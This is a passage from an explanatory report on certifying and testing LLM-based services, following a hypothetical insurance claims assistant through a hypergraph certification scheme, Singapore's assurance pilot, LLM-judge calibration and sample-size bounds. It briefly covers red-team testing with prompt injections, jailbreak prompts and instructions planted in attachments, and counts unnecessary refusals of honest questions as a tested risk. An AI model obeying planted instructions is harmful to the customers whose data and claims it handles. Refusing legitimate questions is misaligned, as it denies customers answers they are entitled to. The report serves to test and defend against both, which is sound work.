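| Definition | "Robustness" may refer to typing errors, jailbreaks or the quality of generated code | Define each property by the checks that establish it |
| Measurement | Reference answers need human labour, word-matching scores miss meaning, and LLM judges are unreliable | Attach evidence collection to specific behaviours |
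| Life cycle | Assessors usually look only at output | Collect evidence from training through to the finished product |

The checks also depend on what the model does in the application. In a standalone application, such as a chatbot, its output goes straight to a user. In an artifact-generation application, the model writes something, such as program code, that another component uses. In a decision-making application, it picks one of several options and the application acts on the choice. The insurer's assistant is mostly a standalone application, but its checker decides which drafts go to a human reviewer, which is closer to decision-making. Many real services probably mix types.

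The four dimensions follow the life cycle:

- Pre-training is the model's initial, general training, including the data.
- Adaptation is how somebody tailored the model to a task, by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in the prompt.
- Inference is the use of the model, and the evidence consists of its inputs and outputs.
- Artifact is the finished output and its effect on whoever or whatever uses it.

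When adaptation happens through the prompt, as in the standalone and decision-making types, the scheme merges it with inference. None of the four dimensions corresponds to the workflow. Document search and filters fall under inference, and software that acts on the output falls under the artifact dimension. Human review has no obvious place, so an authority certifying the insurer's assistant would have to decide where to put it.

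### Acceptable behaviours in a hypergraph

An ordinary software test compares the output with one expected result. This does not work well for an LLM, because its output can change from run to run and several outputs may be acceptable. When the customer asks about her burst pipe, the assistant could explain that the answer depends on the date, ask her for the date, or pass the question to a person. Each response needs a different follow-up check. If the assistant asks for the date, for example, the laboratory needs to supply one and see whether the assistant then applies the thirty-day limit.

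Bena and colleagues represent such alternatives with a hypergraph, in which an arrow can run from one group of points to another, rather than only from one point to another as in an ordinary graph. An authority can therefore specify that the laboratory must complete two checks before starting three others. It can also draw two arrows from the same point to represent alternatives.

The certification model is a pair:

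CM = (p, B)

Here p is a short label for the property, such as "robustness", and B is the hypergraph. B has five parts: one for collecting evidence in each of the four dimensions, and a fifth for combining the results. Each point in the first four parts is a verification step, written as a pair (t, s), where t is the thing under examination and s is what the laboratory does to it. For instance, t could be a validation set (data that developers hold back to check a model during training) and s a check of how varied the data is.

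A guard is a rule attached to a step. It uses the evidence from that step to select the next arrow, so the laboratory's route depends on what the application does. Once the checks in a dimension end, an assessment function turns their evidence into an outcome for that dimension. A global assessment function then produces the overall verdict from these outcomes.

A verification path is a complete set of connected checks leading to the global assessment function. It begins at steps with no incoming arrows. If a step has alternative outgoing arrows, the path includes only one of them. The model must contain at least one such path, since otherwise no application could earn the certificate.

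This definition equates the property with whatever the checks establish, which removes the ambiguity within a single certificate. But two certificates for "robustness" may be based on very different checks. An insurer comparing two assistants would have to read both hypergraphs, unless the authority had used the same one for both.

### Six steps to a certificate

The worked example is an application that writes deployment files, which tell a platform how to run a program on a group of servers. Its developers adapted the model using files from public repositories. The property being certified is robustness.

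For adaptation, the laboratory first inspects the sources of those files. A guard then selects one of two branches, depending on whether the repositories contain mostly templates. The acceptable developer practices are data augmentation, which adds altered versions of existing examples, and curriculum learning, in which the model trains on easy examples before hard ones.

To test inference, the laboratory asks the application for a file that will keep a service available if something breaks. If the file runs several copies of the service without balancing the load between them, the laboratory checks that it includes a way to route traffic to the copies, a health check and a recovery rule. If the file uses an elastic load balancer, which adds and removes copies as demand changes, the laboratory checks that it sets a minimum and maximum number of copies. Separate steps test the application's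 response to a jailbreak prompt and the time it takes to answer a simple prompt.

The certification process runs as follows:

1. Initialisation: the laboratory copies the hypergraph and marks the evidence for every step as empty.
2. Source selection: it chooses a starting step that it has not yet visited.
3. Depth-first visit: it performs the check, records the evidence, applies the guard and follows the selected arrow as far as it can. It cannot follow an arrow until all the steps at the arrow's start have succeeded. If some of them remain, it completes those first or begins again from another source. If a check fails, it tries other behaviours.
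4. Pruning: it removes failed and unvisited steps, along with any steps that no longer connect to the rest.
5. Aggregation: it looks for complete verification paths among the remaining steps. If there are none, certification fails.
6. Award: the authority signs a certificate containing the original model and the pruned hypergraph with its evidence.

In the example, the generated file specifies eleven copies of the service, so the laboratory follows the first branch. It finds a component that routes traffic, a health check every ten seconds and an instruction to restart the service whenever it stops. The laboratory prunes the load-balancer step, which it never runs, and the response-time step, which ends in an error. The application still receives its certificate because the remaining steps form a complete path through adaptation, inference and artifact.

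A consumer reading this certificate could compare the two hypergraphs and see that the response-time step is missing, but could not tell from this whether the application failed that check or the laboratory never needed to run it. The laboratory lists failures separately, mainly so that developers can fix them. An insurer should ask for that list too, to find out whether the check failed or was unnecessary.

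The application may take a different route on a second run, such as choosing the load balancer. Bena and colleagues accept this because only routes the authority has approved in advance can earn a certificate. But the certificate records only the behaviour the laboratory observed, and customers may encounter the other route.

### Experiments on order, readability and security

Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. The application uses small inspection programs called probes, which look for problems such as unencrypted storage or access keys unused for 90 days. It has three modules: the first recommends probes, the second writes the files that deploy them, and the third explains the results to non-experts. Each module represents one of the three application types.

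For the recommendation module, the property was resistance to order bias, meaning that its choices should not depend on the order of the list. The group prepared 100 probes for cloud systems. In each trial, a model saw between 10 and 100 of them and had to select the 3, 6, 10 or 15 most relevant. It then saw the same probes in a different random order. If m is the number of probes to select, the score is:

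bias = 1 − (probes selected both times) / m

A score of 0 means the two selections were identical, and 1 means they had nothing in common. The prompts included an instruction to ignore the order. Some also included a sample answer made up of the first or last items from a list, to encourage the bias.

The table gives the average scores. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The last row is a baseline calculated for random selection, not measured in the experiment.

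| Model | Lists of up to 25 | Longer lists | All lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma3:27b | 0.298 | 0.637 | 0.524 |
| mistral:123b | 0.393 | 0.764 | 0.640 |
| llama3.3:70b | 0.362 | 0.810 | 0.661 |
| deepseek-r1:70b | 0.586 | 0.848 | 0.761 |
| Random selection | 0.623 | 0.877 | 0.793 |

Two random selections of m probes from a list of n share a fraction m/n of their choices on average, which gives an expected score of 1 − m/n. A program that always took the first m probes would have the same expected score, because shuffling sometimes leaves the same probe among the first m. Complete dependence on order would therefore produce an average score of about 0.79 in this experiment, not 1, and DeepSeek's score of 0.761 is close to that.

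The random-selection baseline also explains part of the increase on longer lists. Its score rises by 0.25 between the first two columns, while Gemma's rises by 0.34 and Llama's by 0.45, so longer lists seem to make these two models less consistent. However, the score does not separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. To separate them, the laboratory would have to repeat some prompts without shuffling the list, which the published protocol does not include. Many choices may also have been between similarly suitable probes, since all 100 were suitable for cloud systems.

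The misleading sample answers had less effect than the length of the list. DeepSeek averaged 0.786 with them and 0.735 with a random sample answer or none, and Gemma scored about the same either way. Bena and colleagues say the authority would issue a certificate if the bias were below a chosen maximum, but they give no value for it, so the results do not show which of the four tested versions of the module should pass.

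The property tested for the explanation module was readability. The group collected one successful and one unsuccessful result from each of ten probes and had gpt-oss:20b explain each result five times, at four levels of detail in the prompt. They scored the explanations with two formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is based on the length of words and sentences, and the Dale-Chall formula also accounts for how familiar the words are. The limits were 12 for Flesch-Kincaid and 8.99 for Dale-Chall, which correspond to a reader in the last year of high school.

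The module failed at every prompt setting. Its average Flesch-Kincaid scores, between 9.7 and 11.2, were within the limit, but its Dale-Chall scores, between 11.4 and 12.2, were too high. The sentences were simple enough but contained too many unfamiliar words. The most detailed prompt produced the worst Flesch-Kincaid score. An explanation of cloud security can hardly avoid technical terms, so the high Dale-Chall scores may be due as much to the subject as to the module. Asking non-experts what they had understood would have been a more direct test.

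For the deployment module, the property was security. Two models each wrote ten files at each of the four levels of detail. To count as secure, a file had to restrict the program's special system privileges, limit its access to files, and run it under an account without full administrator rights. Isolating the program in a sandbox was a fourth, optional protection. The module passed at a given setting if at least one of the ten files met the requirements.

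With qwen3-coder:30b, all ten files met them at all four levels of detail. With codellama:70b, which was released about two years earlier, four files met them at one intermediate level and one file did at the other, so the model passed at those two levels. No files met them at the lowest or highest level.

All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current service could achieve. *Manifest Test Assessment* (2026) gives a more recent comparison for deployment files. Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, wrote files for a web server in response to three prompts. Given a basic request that did not mention security, none produced a file that met Kubernetes's strictest security profile. Five did when asked for a file suitable for production, and 13 when asked for a secured and hardened one.

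Two of those 13 files did not produce a working server. GPT 5.4's file, for example, directed traffic to a port the server was not listening on. A laboratory that checked only the security settings would have passed it. The authority can prevent this by adding a step that runs the file. It should also require the same prompt wording every time, because the wording affected the results so much.

### How easily an application can pass

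The most questionable rule in the experiments is that one success in several attempts can be enough. Suppose that each file has a 10 percent chance of being secure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one secure file in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So an application that fails nine times out of ten would pass about two times in three. The single secure file from codellama:70b at one setting is also weak evidence about the model's usual performance. With one success in ten independent attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent.

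Bena and colleagues defend a similar rule for readability by pointing out that developers often generate several outputs and keep the best. This defence is reasonable for deployment files, because a simple program can check for the required settings and discard files that lack them. But the program that selects the file is then part of the service, and the laboratory should test the file it selects. The rule is much less suitable for the insurer's assistant, because the customer receives the first reply.

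This weakness is easy to fix within the scheme, because a guard can contain any threshold. The authority could require nine secure files out of ten, or set a limit on the error rate for a larger sample. The hypergraph only determines how the checks are combined, and the authority still has to choose sensible criteria for each one.

Alternative paths can also make a certificate easier to obtain. Some are harmless, such as checking the load balancer if the application uses one, because they give the application no second chance at a test it has failed. Others let an application fail on one path and pass on another. If an undeserving application had a 5 percent chance of passing on each of four independent paths, it would have about a 19 percent chance of passing on at least one.

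In a more serious case, the deployment example's global assessment function accepts either adaptation, inference and artifact together, or pre-training and adaptation alone. With the second combination, an application could earn a robustness certificate without anyone examining a file it had written. The hypergraph is a simplified illustration, and an authority could leave out that combination, but the definitions do not exclude it. The Bloomberg experiment showed that evidence about training is a poor substitute for evidence about output.

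### What remains outside the certificate

The scheme's main aim is to cover the whole life cycle, but this depends on access to evidence about each stage. When a developer keeps details of its training secret, the authority leaves the affected dimensions out of the hypergraph or judges them from the available documents. The builder of the insurer's assistant would probably have no direct evidence about pre-training. If there is also little evidence about adaptation, the assessment comes close to the output-only testing that Bena and colleagues criticise.

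Dropping a dimension also gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. A developer that opens its data to inspection may fail a check it could have avoided by disclosing nothing. The authority could reduce this incentive by marking the omitted dimension "not assessed" beside the verdict. The insurer would then know that the certificate rests on less evidence and could ask the developer for more.

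The experiments do not test the combination of dimensions. The order-bias hypergraph uses only the merged dimension of adaptation and inference, and the readability and security hypergraphs use only the artifact dimension, so each module's verdict depends on one kind of evidence. This leaves open whether evidence about training would improve the verdicts, and how an authority should proceed when the training evidence is good but the output is poor.

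There is also no verdict for the complete application. The group certified the three modules separately, for different properties and with different models. Suppose the recommendation module leaves out an important probe because it was near the end of the list. The deployment module could still write secure files for the chosen probes, and the explanation module could still describe their results in plain language, but the user's report would miss the most serious problem.

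A 2018-style virtual certificate would not solve this, because the modules' certificates contain no evidence about whether the recommendations were right. It would be better to build one hypergraph for the whole application, including steps that examine what each module passes to the next. The definitions seem to allow this, since a verification step can examine any mechanism in the application. The authority would still need a property for the whole application, such as that the final report mentions every serious weakness planted in a test system.

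The authority must also write the hypergraph, listing all acceptable behaviours by hand, which Bena and colleagues describe as a significant burden. Even the list in the small deployment example may be incomplete. Its guard provides for copies without balancing and for an elastic load balancer, but not for a load balancer with a fixed number of copies, which could suit a service with steady demand. An incomplete list can cause a good application to fail, while loosely worded behaviours can let a bad one pass. For the insurer's assistant, "passes the question to a person" might look like a safe behaviour, but a laboratory would also need to check that someone answers.

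The group plans to develop templates of acceptable behaviours that authorities can adapt, and to generate parts of the hypergraph automatically with human supervision. Templates could also make certificates easier to compare if authorities do not change them too much. For secret training processes, the group wants to support partial assessments and to use model cards and similar documents about data. It also hopes to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but this would require access to those internals, which the builder of an assistant on a commercial model usually does not have.

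Bena and colleagues have not yet defined the chain of trust, which covers each participant's role and the rules that govern a certificate over its lifetime. These rules are especially important when the authority relies on the provider to describe the service. The builder of the insurer's assistant knows best what the assistant can do, but it also benefits from a generous list of acceptable behaviours. The published process gives the insurer no part in writing that list, even though the insurer knows which mistakes would hurt its customers.

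## Testing the finished service

The complete application may not work even if its three modules have each been certified. The most direct way to check is to run the insurer's assistant with its search, tools, filters and checker switched on, ask it questions, and mark the replies that customers would have received. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to ask and how to mark the answers. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," says Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted on AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* page. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the two have organised much of the published work on testing finished services.

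### From a risk to a score

AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* describes four choices in designing a test: which risks matter, which metric measures each one, what inputs to give the application, and which evaluator marks the output. For the insurer's assistant, the choices could look like this.

| Risk | Metric | Test inputs | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promising cover that the policy excludes | Share of answers with a false promise | Invented claims with known right answers, some involving long absences | Claims expert, or an LLM judge that has the right answer |
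| Opening another customer's policy | Share of lookups that open the wrong policy | Test customers who share a name | Program that compares policy numbers |
| Obeying text hidden in an attachment | Share of attacks that succeed | Plumbers' reports with planted instructions | Program that checks whether the assistant carried them out |
| Refusing a legitimate question | Share of refusals that were unnecessary | Honest questions about arson, burglary or fraud | Human review of every refusal |

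A team can choose which risks to test for by rating each entry in a long catalogue, or by starting from what would hurt the people affected. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, accepts both approaches. Working through a catalogue gives more assurance when the stakes are high. Starting from harms is quicker, but the team may later have to justify leaving some risks out.

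A metric's name can leave unclear what it measures. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source documents support an answer or only whether they don't contradict it. If the retrieved clauses never mention garden walls, a promise to rebuild one fails the first test but passes the second.

For longer answers, the Starter Kit recommends splitting the text into single claims and comparing them with a reference answer:

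precision = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer for the burst pipe contains four claims: the policy covers burst pipes, a €300 excess applies, the cover lapses once the home has been empty for more than thirty days, and the outcome therefore depends on the date. The search misses the amendment, and the assistant replies that the policy covers burst pipes, the excess is €300 and the insurer will pay for the floor. The retrieved passages support all three of the assistant's claims, so faithfulness is 100 percent. Precision is two out of three, because the assistant promises payment regardless of the date, and completeness is two out of four.

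IMDA suggests that a question-answering service may put precision ahead of completeness, since users can ask another question. That works for users who know what is missing, but a customer who has never heard of the amendment will not ask about it. Giving every fact equal weight can also mislead. In the foundation's example, a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be worthless however many other facts it gets right.

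Test inputs come from four sources. Public benchmarks are suited to testing for general risks such as toxic language, but none of them contains the insurer's amendments. Application-specific data consist of real or invented cases for one service. In simulation, testers invent unusual but honest users, often with a language model's help. In red teaming, they attack the service.

### Singapore's pilot

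IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and published its lessons in May. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions. The testers had to examine the application, not just the model, and had to be independent of whoever built or deployed it.

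Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them only in beta or for selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person in the loop. Fifteen summarised text, 13 used retrieval-augmented generation and ten were chatbots that could hold a conversation. Only three used a model to direct an agent's work, though that share would probably be higher today.

Inaccuracy was the most common concern, listed for 15 applications. Harmful content and breaches of sector rules or internal policy were each listed for nine, unfair bias for five, and security and improper data disclosure for three each. These priorities reflect the sample, since a summarising tool for trained staff is less exposed to outside attackers than a public chatbot is.

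Testers used simulation for ten applications, application-specific data for nine and red teaming for seven. LLM judges and human reviewers each marked answers for 13 or 14 applications. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks.

IMDA and the foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about how firms test but almost none about how well the 17 applications performed. Testers had trouble finding or generating suitable test data for 13 of the applications. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hampered five tests, sometimes because testers could not access the data, the instructions or even the application. In four cases, testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application, and in three they struggled to get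 repeatable results. Deployers also left some high-priority risks untested in the time available.

CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages with an AI agent. The testing firm Advai attacked it with 300 samples from PINT, a public set of prompt injections, and 100 from BIPIA, a public set that hides instructions in outside content. Advai also used 386 tailored prompts written by people, with tricks such as doctored content and role play. The public sets gave a quick first impression, but IMDA reports that testers needed the tailored prompts to uncover weaknesses specific to the service. IMDA does not report how many attacks succeeded.

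Tookitaki's assistant helps money laundering investigators write up their cases. The testing firm Resaro added missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors to 100 ordinary queries, then checked whether the assistant's output had the right amounts, dates and names. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) recommends that developers build in tracing and detailed logs from the start, because testers can't easily add them afterwards.

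### Looking at the steps between

Changi General Hospital's application shows what testers can do with that kind of access. It reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The usual test compares its final summary with an expert's. The testing firm SoftServe added two further tests:

1. Compare the facts the model extracted with a list of facts approved by an expert.
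2. Put the extracted facts through the guideline's own decision tree, and compare the result with the application's recommendation.

Both are simple programs, so they don't depend on an LLM judge. They also help locate a fault. If the facts are wrong, the model misread the reports. If the facts are right but the recommendation differs from the decision tree's, the model misapplied the guideline. AI Verify Foundation's case summary, *CGH x Softserve* (2025), adds that the system can automatically send low-confidence cases to a person. That only helps if the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low, which a tester can check with the same labelled reports.

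Inspecting the steps is useful even when the final answers look good. The Starter Kit describes an application that answers correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents. The insurer's assistant could do this by relying on what the model learned in training about typical home policies, and it would then fail on the first unusual policy. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software, describes how its CoCoBench test deals with a similar problem. Evaluators mark the finished legal document together with a record of what the system cited and whether each source supports the claim.

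A tester can test a component by running it alone, or by switching it off and seeing how the whole service changes. The insurer cares about how many wrong answers reach customers with and without the assistant's checker, which the second method measures.

Step-by-step results can't replace a test of the final answers, for the same reasons that scores are hard to combine. They also require logs that a builder may not want to share, so an insurer that wants these results should ask for access to the logs before it signs the contract.

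### The sandbox and the current Starter Kit

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published report, but brings no regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The applications tested by the latest 13 pairs included a hiring agent, an accounting application with autonomous agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

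One of the 13, LawNet AI, is close to the insurer's assistant. It answers legal research questions from cases and legislation. Resaro tested it for correctness, leaks of its hidden instructions, and stability when users reword a question or make typing errors. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reports that general-purpose methods for generating test questions did not suit the law. Newer decisions can supersede older ones, and a small change in a question's framing can change the right answer. Insurance wordings have both problems. A test question that omits how long the house was empty has no single right answer, so a judge with a fixed reference answer would mark some good replies as wrong.

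The published cases are more useful as examples of how to test an application than as a sample of the market. Deployers volunteer, agree on a tester through commercial negotiation and know that a report will be published, so a firm that expects embarrassing results has little reason to apply. In 2026 the AI Verify Foundation began accrediting testing firms, and it has announced the first batch. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* covers the competence of the firms, so a test by an accredited firm does not accredit the application.

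The Starter Kit draws on the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies. A 2025 draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Version 1.0, from January 2026, adds bias in decision-making and widens the hallucination category to include inaccuracy in general. It tells testers to examine the application's output first and then its components. Tests for AI agents and for applications that handle images or sound still need work, and IMDA had not yet finished several of the benchmarks it recommends, including those on Singapore's law and general facts about the country.

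The kit sets no universal pass mark. Organisations should set their own before testing, with "hard gates" for failures they cannot accept even once. For other risks, they can compare the application with human staff, rival products, its previous version or the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe responses, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. However, even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation.

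IMDA lets a builder relax a threshold after seeing the results if the failures prove minor or other safeguards contain them. This is more questionable, even though IMDA requires evidence and a written record. An insurer should ask for both the original and final thresholds, because a builder that has just failed its own test will find it easy to see the failures as minor.

Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing software, can run tests from the foundation's starter kit and convert the score into a grade from A to E. In the example in *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user chooses how many prompts to run. The grade means little without that number, because an A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 500. A common standard may eventually make such results easier to compare. Singapore has proposed one for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC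 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

### Where ready-made metrics run out

A builder can look for existing metrics instead of inventing its own. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape* (2025), Helmer, Stein and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS list 43 metrics suited to monitoring LLM-based systems in operation and 23 tools for calculating them. One metric can serve several objectives. They assigned 28 to robustness, 20 to performance and 14 to safety, but only eight to fairness, seven to transparency and four to privacy. They found none for data governance, digital security or environmental sustainability.

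The list has no metrics under digital security, but this gap is smaller than it looks because Helmer and colleagues place metrics for prompt injection and attack success rate under other objectives. The shortage of privacy metrics is more serious, since all four depend on an LLM judge and two are general scoring methods that a user could apply to anything. For the assistant's worst privacy risk, though, the builder can write a short program that compares the number of the policy the assistant opened with the customer's login, which will be more reliable than any LLM judge. Data governance and energy use are hard to measure from the assistant's answers, so an assessor would look for evidence of them in records.

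Helmer and colleagues examined 23 tools and found 11 of the metrics in none of them, including one for whether an agent calls the right tool with the right inputs. The true number is probably smaller, because they cite the documentation of one of those tools, Ragas, as their source for the tool-call metric. They completed the search in April 2025 and expected the results to become outdated quickly, but their broader findings are more likely to last. No single tool covers nearly everything, and the most widely available metrics, led by toxicity, rely on LLM judges.

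### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the service's answer and marking instructions, sometimes with source documents or a reference answer. In the simplest version, the instructions describe a good answer in ordinary language and the judge returns a score. In a more controlled version, the judge marks each claim separately, as the assistant's built-in checker does. In another, the judge follows a decision tree, which makes the result more repeatable.

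LLM judges are cheap enough to mark thousands of answers and can recognise when differently worded sentences mean the same thing. But they can score the same answer differently when they are run again or their instructions are reworded, and they can favour longer answers. They may also miss the kinds of errors that the model they are marking tends to make. The consultancy PwC, which builds testing tools around LLM judges, says it has not seen such bias in its own assessments. The studies of correlated errors mentioned earlier are still a reason to check for it, particularly when the judge and the service use models from the same developer.

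A judge's accuracy depends on the task, the instructions and the documents supplied, so a general accuracy figure would not help the insurer much. Helmer and colleagues call the general reliability of judges unclear. In its 2026 guidance, IMDA names GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples of judges, but still tells organisations to have experts check a sample of the verdicts. Stronger models have appeared since, but a builder would have to test whether they mark insurance answers better.

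Calibration means comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human experts on the same answers. The experts first agree on what counts as a failure. They then mark a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts and write down their reasons, which help the builder improve the judge's instructions. Answers used for that purpose should not also serve to measure its accuracy. From a fresh sample, the builder can estimate s, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and a, the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share f of all answers in the main test, the estimated error rate e is:

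e = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose the judge flags 5 percent of the assistant's answers, and calibration suggests it catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of right ones. The estimated error rate is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8 percent. If the judge actually flags 4 percent of right answers, the estimate falls to 1.3 percent. With 200 right answers in the calibration sample, the difference between 2 and 4 percent is only four answers, which could easily be chance. A builder that reports a corrected error rate should also report the number of human labels behind it.

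Rare failures make this harder. If five answers in 1,000 contain a false promise of cover, the same judge will flag about four of them along with 20 good answers. A claims expert can read all 24 and discard the false alarms, but won't see the fifth false promise because the judge passed it. Reading 100 of the answers the judge passed would give only about a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The builder can estimate s more efficiently by planting known errors, provided they resemble the mistakes the assistant makes.

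If the builder tests the assistant with the same judge, instructions and retrieved passages that its built-in checker uses, nearly every delivered answer will pass, because the checker has already held back the ones it would flag. The test would then measure how consistent the judge is. To avoid this, the builder has to give the test judge information that the checker lacks, such as the full policy and an expert's answer.

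### How many cases are enough

Even a perfect evaluator leaves uncertainty about failures that did not occur in the test. If the assistant fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 cases, the bound is 0.99 percent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

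The Starter Kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to expose common faults, but 50 clean answers are still compatible with a failure rate of 5.8 percent. Both the pilot report and the Starter Kit mistakenly state that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent, and reaching 99.99 percent takes about 92,000 prompts. This strengthens both documents' argument that brute-force testing is a poor way to find very rare failures.

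The cases also have to be independent. If a language model produces 300 questions by rewording 30 originals, and the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, the builder has only 30 independent cases and a bound of 9.5 percent. Likewise, running one question ten times shows whether the assistant is consistent but adds no new situations.

The bound also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. Suppose 15 of the 300 questions, or 5 percent, concern homes left empty for more than thirty days. The assistant could fail on 18 percent of such questions and still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 15 right. With the original mix, that weakness would make 0.9 percent of all answers wrong, which is within the bound. If a cold winter raises the share of these questions to 20 percent, the same assistant would get 3.6 percent of all answers wrong. This problem is worse for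 security tests, because attackers who find a method that works will keep using it.

The insurer can watch for such shifts once the assistant is running, and the builder can prepare for them by setting a sample size for each important group of questions. To keep the bound for long absences near 1 percent, whatever their share of the traffic, the builder needs 300 error-free cases about long absences alone.

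## What a provider can tell its customers in documents

An insurer that buys an assistant will rarely run all of these tests itself. It reads about most of them in the builder's own documents, and about the model in documents that the builder passed on but did not write. What it can learn from them depends on whether they cover the model or the whole service.

### FactSheets and what followed

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposed that suppliers of AI services describe them in a standard document. The idea comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard or technical rule. The declaration is often voluntary, and the manufacturer does the tests itself, whereas a certificate requires tests by an outside party.

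Researchers had recently proposed similar documents for datasets. Arnold and colleagues wanted one for the finished service, partly because a service can contain many models. A speech translation service, for example, may use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result, all hidden from the customer. Customers also tend to know less about machine learning than the people who built the service, so they need the facts in a standard form, like a nutrition label. Finally, knowing whether each component is safe isn't enough to tell whether the whole system is safe.

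A FactSheet covers a service's purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data, models and versions). Suppliers state, for example, which datasets they used for testing, how well the service is likely to perform on different data, and when they last updated the models. They may keep an algorithm secret for competitive reasons, but they should still name its general type and provide sample outputs.

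The rules on changes would suit LLM-based services well. Any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, and a supplier can add test results to an existing version but cannot remove them. The assistant's builder could not delete a fairness test that the assistant had failed, but could still leave the result out from the start. Arnold and colleagues wanted standards to fix the metrics and test conditions, because suppliers might otherwise choose ones that flatter their service. They also wanted the standards to define these precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests.

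Ideally, a supplier that buys components would attach the component makers' own FactSheets. Arnold and colleagues expected market pressure to persuade reluctant makers, as when retailers make demands of their suppliers. That expectation fits the LLM market poorly, because a small service provider has little leverage over a model developer with millions of customers.

Most of the documentation that followed covered models. Soon after the IBM proposal first appeared, another group proposed model cards, which became the usual format. IBM built factsheets into its software for managing AI models, and the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, uses the name for a form it asks vendors to complete. No standard declaration for complete LLM-based services seems to have caught on.

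### What cards and component lists cover

The insurer may receive several other kinds of document, and their names are a poor guide to their scope.

| Document | Usual author | Contents | Coverage of the workflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Model developer | Intended uses, test procedures and results under various conditions | Usually none |
| System card | Model developer | The model's abilities, risks and safety tests, often with the developer's own safeguards | The developer's workflow only |
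| Service card | Cloud vendor | Intended uses, limits and design choices of a ready-made service, with advice on using it | The vendor's service, which may be one part of the builder's |
| Component list | Whoever assembles the service | Software, models, data sources and outside services, with versions and licences | The parts, without their performance |
| FactSheet | Service supplier | Purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage | The complete service |

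"System card" is the most misleading name, because the system it describes is the model plus whatever safeguards its developer has added. A builder that uses the model through a programming interface may get only some of those safeguards. Service cards, which Amazon's cloud division began publishing in 2022, do cover a complete service, but if the assistant used an Amazon service to turn speech into text, the card would cover the transcription and none of the later steps.

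The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls a list of a service's components a service bill of materials. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend that customers request one before they adopt a service and again after each major update. The insurer could use the list to confirm that the drafting model and the checker come from different developers. It might also notice last year's policy wordings among the data sources. It could not tell from the list whether the search finds amendments, or that the checker receives only what the search returned. For that, the builder has to describe the order in which the parts run and what information each one receives.

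### Dividing responsibility among the firms

When several firms contribute to a service, each may assume that another has dealt with a risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is meant to prevent this. It is a spreadsheet of security measures, called controls, with a column showing which kinds of firm are responsible for each. The current version has 247 controls in 18 domains, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

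The matrix has five roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* set out what evidence should pass from one role to the next, and the table applies this to the insurer's assistant.

| Role in the matrix | In the example | Evidence it hands on |
| --- | --- | --- |
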